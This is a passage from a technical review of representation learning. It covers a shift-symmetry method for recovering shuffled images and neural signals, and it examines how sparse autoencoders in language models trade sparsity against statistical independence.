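Their model learns an operation that plays the part of shifting the image by one pixel, together with a filter that reads out the signal. Training has three aims:

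- The output's distribution should stay the same after a shift.
- The total correlation of the output values should be low, which favours a filter that responds to one small area.
- The output's entropy should be high, so that the model does not discard the signal.

Efe and Ozakin support this with proofs under specific conditions. For example, one part of the argument covers only a one-dimensional signal that wraps around at its ends.

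On shuffled handwritten digits cropped to 15 × 15 pixels, the recovered images had a correlation of 0.995 with the originals, compared with 0.790 for the best alternative. For 27 × 27 crops, the figures were 0.947 and 0.702. On one type of synthetic signal, removing the total correlation term reduced the correlation from 0.981 to 0.010, and removing the shift term reduced it to 0.012, so neither term works alone. Neighbouring pixels in the true image are dependent, so its total correlation is not zero, but a low value is still useful because of the symmetry assumption.

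They also applied the method to the activity of 110 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex while the mouse viewed striped patterns at six angles. The model's estimates, made without angle labels, had a circular correlation of 0.851 with the true angles, compared with 0.551 for the better of two standard methods. This is encouraging evidence from real data, but they restricted the output to the simplest circular pattern, which suits a factor such as an angle.

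### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers now widely use sparse autoencoders to separate features inside language models. A sparse autoencoder takes the activations x of one layer and approximates them as

x ≈ b + Σ f_i v_i,

where each v_i is a learned direction, f_i is the strength of feature i, and b is a constant. *Position* (2025), a paper on using these models to discover unknown concepts, explains that they can have more latent variables than x has dimensions, but only a few may be active at once. One common way to enforce this is to add a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of f_i.

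The assumption is therefore sparsity, not independence, and the two can favour different codes. Suppose two features are equally common and exactly one is always present, so the activations are (1, 0) or (0, 1). With one latent variable per feature, the absolute values of the latent variables add up to 1. Rotating the code by 45 degrees raises that sum to 1.41, so the sparsity penalty favours the original code. But in the original code each latent variable determines the other, so their total correlation is 1 bit. In the rotated code one latent variable is constant, so the total correlation is zero and a total correlation penalty favours the rotated code.

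A sparsity penalty can favour merging two features that always occur together. If both have an activation of 1, the penalty is 2 when each has its own latent variable, but 1.41 when a single latent variable points between the two features' directions.

*Rectified LpJEPA* (Kuang, Dagade and colleagues, 2026) combines sparsity with independence in image models that learn similar representations for two altered versions of a picture. An earlier method pushed the features towards independent normal distributions, which look the same after any rotation. *Rectified LpJEPA* uses normal distributions with the negative values set to zero, which change shape when rotated. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, classification accuracy fell sharply only when more than about 95% of the values were zero. But accuracy does not measure whether the features match the true factors, and the guarantee of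 linear ICA does not apply because the encoder is nonlinear.

The features that a sparse autoencoder learns also depend on the random seed. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders with 131,000 latent variables, trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared only 30% of their features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that similar behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features. If the data and the sparsity assumption fixed the features in practice, training with different seeds should produce mostly the same ones.

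Mutual information can measure how well a feature distinguishes two datasets. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), which is about changing a language model's behaviour through its features, uses the mutual information between whether a feature is active and which of two equally likely datasets a text came from. A feature active for 40% of the texts in dataset A and 10% of those in dataset B carries 0.09 bits. A feature always active for A and never for B carries 1 bit, the maximum.

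In this work, "identifiability" refers to this quantity, which measures how well a feature identifies the dataset, not whether the data determine the features. A feature could carry the full bit of information about the dataset while mixing several properties that differ between the datasets, such as language and topic. It could also be informative without affecting the model's answers. To find features that do affect them, *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) applies attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how the output would change if a feature's activation changed.

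Information measures provide little evidence about whether these features in large language models match true factors. MIG and similar scores require labels for the factors, and nobody has a complete list of the factors behind ordinary text.
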